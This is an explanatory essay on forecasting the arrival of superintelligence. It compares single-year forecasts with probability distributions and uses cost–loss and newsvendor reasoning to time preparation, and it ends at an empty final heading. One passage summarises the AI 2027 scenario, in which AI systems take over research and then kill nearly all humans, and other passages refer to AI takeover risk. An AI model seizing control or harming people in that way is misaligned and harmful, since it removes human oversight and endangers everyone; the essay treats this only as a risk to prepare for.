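# Forecasting superintelligence to prompt preparation: single dates or probability-weighted scenarios

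## What does a distribution of arrival dates say that a single date does not?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. People who expect it within years or decades often want others to prepare, and they make their case by forecasting its arrival date, the time at which AI first reaches a stated level. Some name a single year. Others publish a probability for every year, or describe several possible futures with a probability for each. The form of the forecast affects what listeners learn and, quite possibly, what they do.

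Preparation includes research on keeping very capable systems under control, laws that bind the companies building them, emergency plans for a government that may have only weeks to respond, and institutions with the staff and authority to carry out those plans. These take very different amounts of time. An official can draft an emergency plan in months, while an academic field takes about a decade to grow. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls first meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

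Many published forecasts concern a lower threshold than superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as good as humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Forecasters define it differently, so an AGI forecast means little without its definition. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the air above it. Hikers can't say at which step they entered the cloud, but the idea of being inside it was useful when they were planning in the valley. Similarly, the term AGI becomes less useful as AI gets close to the threshold, and Ord thinks this has begun to happen. In February 2026, for example, a piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier systems already count as AGI. Ord's own forecasts are for "transformative AI", by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific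 and technological progress.

### Point forecasts, distributions and scenarios

A point forecast gives one value, such as a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his past forecasts, including a January 2025 statement that his median year for AGI was still 2027. A forecast distribution assigns a probability to every possible arrival date, including "never". Kokotajlo also publishes a distribution, and he takes his median from it.

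A scenario is a connected account of one way events could unfold. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague account is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even if each is unlikely.

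Weighted scenarios are mutually exclusive scenarios that cover every possibility, each with a probability, so the probabilities add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster could assign a probability to each of four cases: AGI arrives during this US presidential term, during the next one, during the one after that, or later, if ever.

All of these forms assume that someone can supply the numbers. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. The debate in November 2026 was an example. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic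 redacted the most important evidence before publication. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the METR report as the main reason to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the same event at under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling far shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts project, and that the gap is widening. These writers disagree about the probability and also about the model, since Naam does not accept that trends on tidy benchmark tasks carry over to messy ones.

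### Reading one forecaster's distribution

Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 is a good example because he is a leading figure among people who expect AI to arrive soon and Ord reports it in some detail. Its milestone is AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which in the terms used above is AGI with a high bar but not superintelligence. A system much better than the best experts would also meet this milestone, so the probability of superintelligence by any given date can be no higher than the figures below.

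Kokotajlo's single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, leaving a 10% chance of earlier arrival and a 10% chance of later arrival or none.

Arrival by the most likely year is still improbable because the curve has a steep left side and a long right tail. The curve cannot begin before the date of the forecast, because the milestone had not arrived by then, but it has no limit on the right. Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes the curve more lopsided. If twelve units of progress remain and the pace could be four, three, two or one units a year, the wait would be three, four, six or twelve years. Each equal drop in pace adds more time than the last, so a forecaster who considers these paces equally likely will get dates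 that cluster early and spread out later.

In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode, the median and the mean (the average date, weighted by probability) are the same date, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster reports. A long right tail makes them differ. The mode stays at the peak, while the median moves later, to the date with half the probability on each side. The mean moves later still, because it depends on how late the dates in the tail are as well as on how probable they are.

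Ord's division of the same distribution by presidential term gives 28% to the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. As a rough calculation, if each of the first three shares is placed at the middle of its term, the mean is about 2035 if the remaining 24% falls on average in 2050, and about 2047 if it falls on average in 2100. The twelve-year difference comes entirely from a guess about the far future, which does not change the mode or the median. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value. This is a good reason for forecasters of arrival dates to report medians, and for readers to be suspicious of an "average" date.

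### What waiting does to the forecast

The division by term is a set of weighted scenarios, and unlike a single year, it shows how the forecast should change as time passes without the milestone. Suppose the milestone has not arrived by January 2029 and the forecaster has learned nothing else relevant. The 28% for the current term drops to zero. The other three cases keep their proportions to one another but must now add up to 100%, so each is divided by the remaining 72%. The chance for the term that is just beginning rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%. The last column below repeats the step for January 2033.

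| Arrival | Early 2026 | If nothing by January 2029 | If nothing by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 33% | 65% |

Three uneventful years would thus make arrival in the following four years more likely than it had looked at the start, and would also push the median back from 2030 to early 2033. Both follow from the same arithmetic, without any change of mind. The median was about four years away in early 2026 and would still be about four years away in January 2029. Someone who had heard only "2030" would probably take the later date as a change of mind.

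If a forecast gives only a single year and that year ends without superintelligence, the listener cannot tell whether the forecaster should now predict next year, predict ten years from now, or admit to being wrong.

In practice forecasters also learn other things while they wait, and these can shift a forecast more than the passage of time does. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, as the AI Futures Project reconstructs it, fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then drifted back to December 2030 by January 2026. The copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that circulated in April reports that his and Lifland's medians for top-expert-level AI had both moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter forecasts again and clarified that its dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing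 it. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, were giving a 35–65% chance of top-expert-level AI before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The early-2026 figures are therefore out of date as a guide to Kokotajlo's view, but the same way of reading them applies to any distribution that he or anyone else publishes next.

### Which number is the forecast?

A forecaster who has a full distribution but can give only one year must choose which feature of the distribution to report. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) showed that which forecast scores best depends on how error is measured. He simulated a very volatile asset price and had three imaginary forecasters predict it 100,000 times. A statistician who knew the process that generated the price always predicted its true mean, an optimist always predicted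 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. When Gneiting divided that distance by the forecast, the optimist came first.

The pessimist's lower absolute error does not show a better understanding of the asset. The simulated price, like an arrival date, has a long right tail, and its median is less than half its mean. Absolute error rewards forecasts near the median, but the statistician forecast the mean. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, who knew both the process and which measure would apply, and who did at least as well as the others on every measure.

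His general result is that a point forecast has a clear meaning only under one of two conditions. Either the forecaster knows in advance which error measure will apply, or the person who asks for the forecast names the feature wanted, such as the mean or the median, and then judges the answer by a measure that suits it. In the first case the best answer is the value that makes the expected error smallest:

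$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_F\,[S(x, Y)]$$

Here *F* is the forecaster's distribution, *Y* the date that actually occurs, *x* the date the forecaster names and *S* the penalty for the gap between them. For absolute error, the best date to name is the median. Moving the named date one year later adds a year to the error in every future where the event comes before that date, and removes a year in every future where it comes after. The move therefore lowers the expected error as long as the later futures have more than half the probability, which stops being true at the median. Squared error penalises large misses far more heavily, which moves the best answer towards the tail, to the mean.

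Measures that fit a feature in this way also encourage honest forecasts. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide to using such measures, compares a strictly fitting one to a truth serum, because forecasters can expect a worse score if they report anything other than the requested feature.

Applied to Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the result gives four different years, each of them the right answer for somebody.

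| How the listener will judge the forecast | Best single answer | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Right year or wrong year, nothing in between | Mode | 2028 |
| Distance from the true date | Median | 2030 |
| Squared distance from the true date | Mean | About 2035 to 2047, or no value at all |
| Each year of arriving earlier than forecast costs nine times as much as each year of arriving later | Date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival | 2027 |

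The last row is the most relevant to people who want others to prepare. A planner who would suffer much more from a surprise than from preparing too early should use an early percentile rather than the median. The nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration. The right single date depends on how much the planner would lose by preparing too late or too early, which the forecaster usually does not know. If the forecaster publishes a distribution, each planner can choose the date that fits their own situation.

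People who ask for a single forecast rarely specify which feature of the distribution it should report. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that forecasters are asked for their "best prediction" with no definition of "best", so some report means, some medians, some modes and others various percentiles. AI forecasting has the same problem, and some of its models produce another kind of date. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the modal year, the median arrival date, and the date its computer model produces when every input is set to its median value. That last date sometimes differs a good deal from the median of the model's full set of simulated runs. The group says several newspapers in late 2025 and early 2026 compared its old modal year with a new date produced from median inputs, and reported the difference as a change of view.

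### Ord's case for a broad distribution

One could accept all of this and still hold a narrow distribution, say one with nearly all its probability between 2027 and 2029. Ord argues that almost nobody is entitled to one. His conclusion is that people should stop choosing between "short" and "long" timelines and adopt broad ones. (He also draws advice about planning from this, which bears on when preparation should start.)

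Ord begins with disagreement among experts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI-trends institute Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are well informed. Ord says that anyone who holds a narrow distribution around either view must think it very unlikely that the equally capable people on the other side see the matter more clearly, though among equals that happens half the time. Giving weight to both views widens the distribution. If one expert puts 90% on arrival by 2030 and another puts 10% on it, an even mixture puts 50% on it and keeps substantial probability on both early and late dates.

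How far this goes depends on whether the disagreeing experts are equals on the question. Someone who has watched automation from inside an AI company may think that outsiders lack the decisive evidence. Ord answers that the experts come from several fields, and that no single person is well placed to judge the evidence and rules of thumb they use. That seems right as a default, though it is weaker where one side has predicted better in the past. Amodei and Erdil were also forecasting different milestones. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2045 comes from this difference, and that part gives nobody a reason to be less sure about when either milestone will arrive. Ord himself warns that forecasts can be compared only if their definitions match.

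His other argument avoids this problem because it is based on how unsure individual experts say they are. Kokotajlo's interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Ord cites leading estimates that Epoch AI collected that year, in which every 80% interval spans at least 50 years. He also cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, whose combined forecasts have 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries. Those combined dates moved about 30% closer to the present between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so opinion does not seem settled. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038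 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

I think this is the stronger of the two arguments, because an outsider's narrow forecast seems hard to defend when the specialists' own forecasts are wide.

 

Much of the evidence dates from 2023, however, and some forecasters have since moved a lot of probability into the next year or two. Even so, in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave top-expert-level AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves the same range for 2028 and after. They also report that their most aggressive model-based distribution, from less than three months earlier, had put under 4% on the acceleration they now infer from METR's findings. People who model this full-time were too confident about a quantity only a few months ahead, which supports Ord's advice but weakens the case for his late median.

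In Ord's experience, most people hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event has not happened, though academics may hope they will hear it as a median. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo had said "four years", almost everyone would have understood "between three and five" and missed both the 10% chance of arrival within a year or so and the 10% chance of a wait beyond 25 years. He cites no survey for this and relies on his own judgement of how people talk.

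Ord also suspects that single numbers make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person might say that AI could transform the world in just a few years, and another that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true of his own distribution. The first person is pointing to an early possibility because the stakes would be so high, and the second is saying where more of the probability lies.

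Ord prefers to tell policymakers that forecasters have no idea when superintelligence will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He grants that this understates the information in the distribution. The distribution gives a specific probability, 28%, that superintelligence will arrive within the current term, and a government that heard only "no idea" might well do nothing to prepare for that possibility.

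### The case for naming a year

A single date has advantages. It fits in a headline or a minister's briefing, whereas Kokotajlo's distribution takes at least three numbers and some explanation. Ord imagines the policymaker understanding the distribution only after someone has talked it through. A year is also easy to remember. Ord remarks on the vast number of people who heard about *AI 2027*, but that scenario also had a dramatic story, so it is unclear how much the year in its title contributed to its reach. Institutions often need one value too, since a budget covers a particular year and a law takes effect on a particular day. Gneiting, who believes forecasts should be probabilistic, lists decision-making, reporting requirements and communication among the reasons point forecasts persist.

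The best argument for a date is that people can check it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true. The post still credits the company for making a prediction, and tries to define the milestone precisely enough for events to prove the prediction true or false. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution can't be tested this way. Arrival in either 2027 or 2045 would fall inside his 80% interval, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether 28% was the right number. People can also check a dated account along the way. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that they were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

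The check is fair only if the forecaster meant the date as a prediction that would probably come true. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but by his own figures there was a 73% chance that it would pass without the milestone. Shortening his forecast to "2028" would have set him a test he expected to fail. Ord worries that such failures discredit both the forecaster and the wider community. A partial remedy is to define the milestone better and also predict what will happen on the way there, as Redwood Research wished Anthropic had done. Forecasts of nearer events give listeners something to check before the final date, and they can give probabilities as easily as years.

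## When should preparation start if the arrival date is uncertain?

A planner who accepts a forecaster's probabilities still has to decide when to start hiring staff, drafting a law or funding a laboratory. The start date depends on the forecast, the cost of preparation and how much harm preparation would prevent. Meteorologists have studied the same choice for about a century, because councils must decide whether to grit roads, and growers whether to protect orchards, knowing only the chance of ice or frost.

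### The cost–loss rule

The meteorologist David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains the standard model with one user and one kind of bad weather, such as ice on a road. Protection costs *C* whether or not the ice comes. Without protection, the user loses *L* if it comes and nothing if it doesn't. When the chance of ice is *p*, going unprotected costs *pL* on average, so the user should protect whenever

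$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If protection would prevent only part of the damage, *L* is that part. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is therefore worth taking once the forecast probability exceeds 10%. Richardson traces the model to Ångström in 1922, while *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits Thompson's 1952 work.

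The threshold is often very low. Richardson lists these estimates of *C/L*: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A grower with a ratio of 0.02 who protects the trees whenever the chance of frost is 2% will do so about fifty times for each frost and still break even.

Such users get little from a yes-or-no forecast. Richardson compared two forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, made five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. One came from a single run of a weather model, and the other was a probability based on many runs. With the single run, users whose ratio was near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. All users gained more from the probabilities,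 as long as each acted at their own threshold.

People who fear a catastrophe from superintelligence have a low ratio by their own account, so the users below 0.2 are the relevant comparison. The comparison is only partial because meteorologists can check thousands of past forecasts against the weather and correct probabilities that run too high or too low. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so its forecasters can't do the same. The rule still applies to a single case if the planner accepts *p* and wants the lowest expected cost. Richardson also notes that the simple model requires numerical costs and a user who cares only about the average. A planner who is especially averse to disaster can assign it a larger *L*, which lowers the threshold further.

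In his Forethought essay, Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts find that outcome credible too. By the cost–loss rule, this is justified only if precautions would cost more than a fifth of the losses they would prevent in an eruption.

### From a probability to a readiness date

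The mayor has to decide whether to act on a risk in one particular year, but a planner preparing for AI has to choose the year to start preparing. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows how the cost–loss ratio can pick out a point on a distribution. Someone with a ratio of 0.1 can look at the 90th percentile of a rainfall forecast and take precautions if it is above zero. A planner can read a distribution of arrival dates in a similar way.

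Let *r* be the readiness date, when preparations are complete. If AI arrives before then, each year of being late costs *u*. If the preparations are complete first, each year of being early costs *o*, which covers upkeep, idle staff and whatever else the money could have bought. *F(r)* is the probability of arrival by *r*. Postponing readiness by a year adds *u* to the cost if AI has already arrived by then, and saves *o* if it hasn't. The expected addition is *uF(r)* and the expected saving is *o*(1 − *F(r)*). Postponing pays until the two are equal, which happens when

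$$F(r^*) = \frac{o}{o+u}$$

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy without knowing the day's demand.

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the date to plan for is the 10% point, the date by which arrival has a 10% chance of having happened. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, that was 2027. Ord's 80% interval begins three years after he wrote, so his 10% point is 2029. He also gives arrival within five years about a one in five chance, so his 20% point is about 2031.

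| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Probability of arrival by the best date | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 10% | 2027 | 2029 |
| Four times as much | 20% | About 2028 | 2031 |
| The same | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| One ninth as much | 90% | After 2050 | About 2126 |

The two medians differ by eight years, but for a planner who mostly fears being late, the readiness dates differ by only two, and part of that gap may come from the forecasts' different milestones. The two men disagree mostly about the later part of the curve, which doesn't affect this planner's date. A forecaster who wants to help such a planner should therefore focus most on the next few years.

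The ratio of nine to one is a guess, but the table shows that a moderate error in it does little harm. At four to one, Ord's date moves by two years. Planning around the median is a much larger mistake. With costs of nine to one, aiming for 2038 instead of 2029 on Ord's distribution would raise the expected cost by roughly as much as 18 years of being early. (This estimate joins his 10%, 20% and 50% points with straight lines.)

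The planner finds the start date by subtracting the time the preparations take from the best date to be ready. A three-year programme should have started in 2024 according to Kokotajlo's distribution, two years before he published it, and in 2026 according to Ord's. A planner who has missed the best start date should start immediately, because every further delay adds to the expected cost, and should consider paying extra to finish sooner. A three-year programme that began in early 2026 would have been ready in early 2029, and Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that the AI he was forecasting would arrive before then.

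Measures that take longer need to start earlier. On Ord's distribution, officials could wait until the middle of 2028 to start a six-month emergency plan, but a research field that takes ten years to grow needed founders by 2019. By this rule, Dafoe started on time, since he was already working on AI governance in about 2016.

### When lateness means a single catastrophe

Measuring harm per year of delay makes sense when the harm builds up. If AI puts many people out of work and a government has no scheme to support them, each further year without one does more damage. Losing control of a superintelligent system would be different, because being ready a month too late could be as bad as being ready ten years too late. The planner then faces a fixed loss, *L*, if AI arrives before preparations are complete, and a yearly cost, *k*, for staying ready.

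The relevant probability is then the chance that AI arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Call it *h*. Going unprepared for one more year saves *k* and adds an expected loss of *hL*. While *h* is rising, the planner should be ready once

$$h = \frac{k}{L}$$

If readiness costs 20 a year and the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the threshold is 2% a year.

Both forecasters' estimates were already above that in early 2026. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance of arrival within a year, and Ord gave 10% over three years, or about 3.5% a year. On either forecast, a planner with these costs should have wanted to be ready immediately, even though the rule for yearly costs allowed a planner using Ord's forecast to wait until 2029. On Ord's figures, a planner could justify another year without preparations only if a year of readiness cost more than about 3.5% of the loss.

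The yearly chance of AI arriving, if it has not arrived already, eventually falls. Ord's figures imply that it averages about 6.5% between 2031 and 2038, but only about 1.8% from 2038 to 2126. At some point after 2038, the chance falls below 2%, and another year of readiness costs more than the risk it covers. That is a reason to stand down, provided the planner could get ready again if the forecast changed.

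A sceptic could accept these probabilities but doubt that the preparations would work. If they would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 4% a year, which is higher than Ord's figures for the first three years. If they would prevent only a hundredth of the loss, the avoidable loss is 10, less than the 20 that a year of readiness costs, and no probability of arrival could justify them. For a catastrophe this large, the decision may depend more on how well the preparations work than on whether the median arrival date is 2030 or 2038.

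### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Governments and charitable funders can choose among projects with very different lead times. They can back some that would help if superintelligence arrives in two years and others that would help only if it takes fifteen.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving it a somewhat larger share of the effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, civil society and academics hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge plenty, and that some may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he says it is hard to see everything they are working on.

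His first argument for slower work is that it can achieve a lot if it has time. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. New research fields, training programmes and careers in government can grow in a similar way, but they do little in their first three years.

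Ord once thought there was no time for him to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the contract, the writing, the wait for publication and at least a year for people to read it. He now thinks he gave this delay too much weight. If there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the risk of coming too late reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth.

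A project's expected value is generally what it would achieve if it pays off before AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it does. On Ord's figures, a five-year project is better than one that pays off immediately if it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much when it pays off in time. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, the chance of a five-year project paying off in time is a little under half, so it would have to achieve more than twice as much. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

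The calculation favors long projects in one respect, because it counts a book at full value even if it takes effect only a month before AI arrives. Ord also accepts that work done now may be worth more because so few people are doing it, and that this can sometimes outweigh the risk of being too late.

### Does effort achieve more if AI comes soon?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of Ord's essay. In a comment on it, however, he argued that most people, or at least most of the talent, should still focus on short timelines. His main reason is leverage, meaning how much a given amount of effort would improve the outcome if AI arrived at a particular time. He thinks leverage is higher if AI comes soon because:

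- few people are working on the problem yet;
- the world will have changed less, so plans made today will fit it better;
- the danger is greater, and for most kinds of work he thinks greater danger means more room to help;
- people tend to think more practically about near events.

He also considers early arrival more likely than Ord does, with maybe a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, but thinks work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

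How much leverage the argument needs depends on the odds of early arrival. Ord thinks arrival after the next five years is four times as likely as arrival within them, so effort aimed at early arrival has to achieve more than four times as much to be the better choice. Greenblatt puts the odds at even, so any advantage is enough. The two could therefore agree about leverage and still give opposite advice. Greenblatt's milestone could be reached some time before Ord's, which would explain part of the difference in their odds.

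MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined the case for leverage in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026). They agree that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon. But if it comes later, those working on it will have more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be two to six times as large. Governments and other funders would probably have increased their spending by then too, so each extra researcher or dollar might make less difference.

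MacAskill and Taylor conclude that the best arrival date to focus on depends on what a person has to offer. Skilled researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have the most leverage if AI comes soon, because there would be no time to train others. They doubt that anyone could effectively spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, so they advise funders to concentrate on arrival around 2035.

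Greenblatt's point about danger also depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is overall. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks it fairly unlikely should expect most of the risk to come from unusually early arrival, and so should work on that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain should focus on later arrival instead, because if an early arrival is nearly hopeless, effort may do more good where people have a real chance of success.

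The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on what happens afterwards. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated humanity's chance of reaching a very good future if it avoided a takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or bargaining. Taylor's estimate was 29% higher if superintelligence arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and MacAskill's was 54% higher. On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point for a 2035 arrival should concentrate on a 2027 arrival only if they could cut that risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

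Those estimates leave out how likely each date is. If we treat "within five years" as the 2027 case and anything later as the 2035 case, Ord's odds raise the requirement to between five and six points, while Greenblatt's even odds leave it at 1.3 to 1.5. This way of combining the odds with the estimates is crude, and the estimates themselves are weak. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of their inputs as guesses they cannot explain, and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. I trust their argument that the value of the future belongs in the calculation, but not their percentages.

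Delaney supports Greenblatt's claim that work on early arrival remains useful later. People who wrongly plan for AI soon will have time to change course, but people who plan for 2040 and are surprised in 2028 will not. The exception is sequential work, such as building a movement or negotiating some kinds of treaty, because nobody can fit ten years of it into two. As Ord fears, some work for early arrival may also discredit the people who gave the warning if AI comes late. Another reader replied to Greenblatt that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. Greenblatt's claim therefore seems sound for safety research and emergency plans, but doubtful for campaigns that stake their reputation on an early date.

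Greenblatt's argument is the stronger one for experienced people who can start work now, and for anyone who shares his odds. It is much weaker for funders and students, whose contributions take time. He also says that work to improve a future without AI takeover may be an exception, because it may have more leverage if AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively agree, and suggest that people doing such work plan for AI arriving more than ten years from now.

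Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early arrival slightly stronger, and suggests planning around the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's distribution and about 2033 on Ord's. As a deadline for being ready, it would suit a planner for whom being late is a little over twice as bad as being early. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic, and thinks people in AI companies and key government posts should focus on earlier dates than high-school students should.

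### Waiting for a better forecast

All the calculations so far treat the forecast as fixed, but forecasts change as evidence comes in, and acting too soon can waste money. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extended the cost–loss model to include this choice. Their example is an outdoor event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday at a low cost, *C*₂, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and perhaps cancel then at a higher cost, *C*₁. Going ahead in bad weather costs *L*, which is higher still. The expected cost of waiting is

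$$p'C_1 + (1-p')\,\hat{p}\,L$$

Here *p′* is the chance, as seen on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel, and *p̂* is the chance of bad weather if the organiser goes ahead. The organiser should wait if the total is less than *C*₂.

Suppose that cancelling costs 20 on Thursday and 40 on Friday, going ahead in bad weather costs 100, and Thursday's forecast puts the chance of bad weather at 30%. If the organiser had to decide on Thursday, cancelling would be right, because going ahead has an expected cost of 30. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that Friday's forecast will put bad weather at 90%, and a 75% chance that it will put it at 10%. The organiser who waits would cancel only if the forecast is 90%, so the expected cost of waiting is 10 for the possible cancellation plus 7.5 for the remaining risk. The total, 17.5, is slightly less than the cost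 of cancelling on Thursday. But if Friday's forecast can only be 25% or 35%, neither figure is high enough to justify paying 40 to cancel. The organiser who waits will go ahead either way, at an expected cost of 30, and should have cancelled on Thursday.

Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts. It led to better decisions overall than three simpler strategies, although the best of the three did better for some combinations of costs. They could estimate how much a forecast was likely to change in a day because they knew the size of the errors in past forecasts, but nobody has a comparable record for AI arrival dates.

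Ord's objection to waiting for more certainty about AI fits this model. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are close, when only hasty and crude measures will be possible. In the example, this is like the organiser being unable to cancel by Friday. Friday's forecast is then useless to the organiser, however accurate it is, so waiting means accepting the full risk.

The objection is strongest for measures with long lead times. Forecasters do learn before the event, sometimes a good deal, but a year's warning that lets a government finish a six-month emergency plan would be too short to found a research field. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were warning that arrival could come within fourteen months, which was too late for a three-year programme that had not yet begun.

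## What happens when a warning names one year?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered more likely, the systems kill nearly all humans in 2030. The group has also kept a public record of its forecasts, so anyone can compare what it believed at a given time with what newspapers, officials and critics took it to believe.

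### How the authors chose 2027

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. The scenario was meant to follow Kokotajlo's view rather than an average of the team's. In February 2025 his median moved to 2028, partly because of arguments that Lifland and another forecaster had been developing. The story was nearly finished by then, and Lifland told the AXRP podcast that moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, so the team left the dates unchanged. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but it was no longer Kokotajlo's median and had never been Lifland's.

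The AI Futures Project later published both men's medians for top-expert-level AI, which it calls AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

No single year could have represented both men's forecasts, or Lifland's own forecast over time. Their forecasts were eleven years apart when they began writing together and three years apart when they published. Lifland moved his median to a date seven years sooner during the drafting, then to one about three and a half years later over the next nine months.

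AI 2027 gave readers mixed signals about how to interpret its date. The introduction called the scenario its authors' "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI and named predictive accuracy as the goal, but it also described the story as one of many possible futures. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

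By then the story had reached a large audience. By the team's count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and JD Vance, the US vice president, referred to the story in an interview in May 2025. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. He gives much of the credit to the writer Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team had included a second, more hopeful ending, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

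### How a forecast became a postponement

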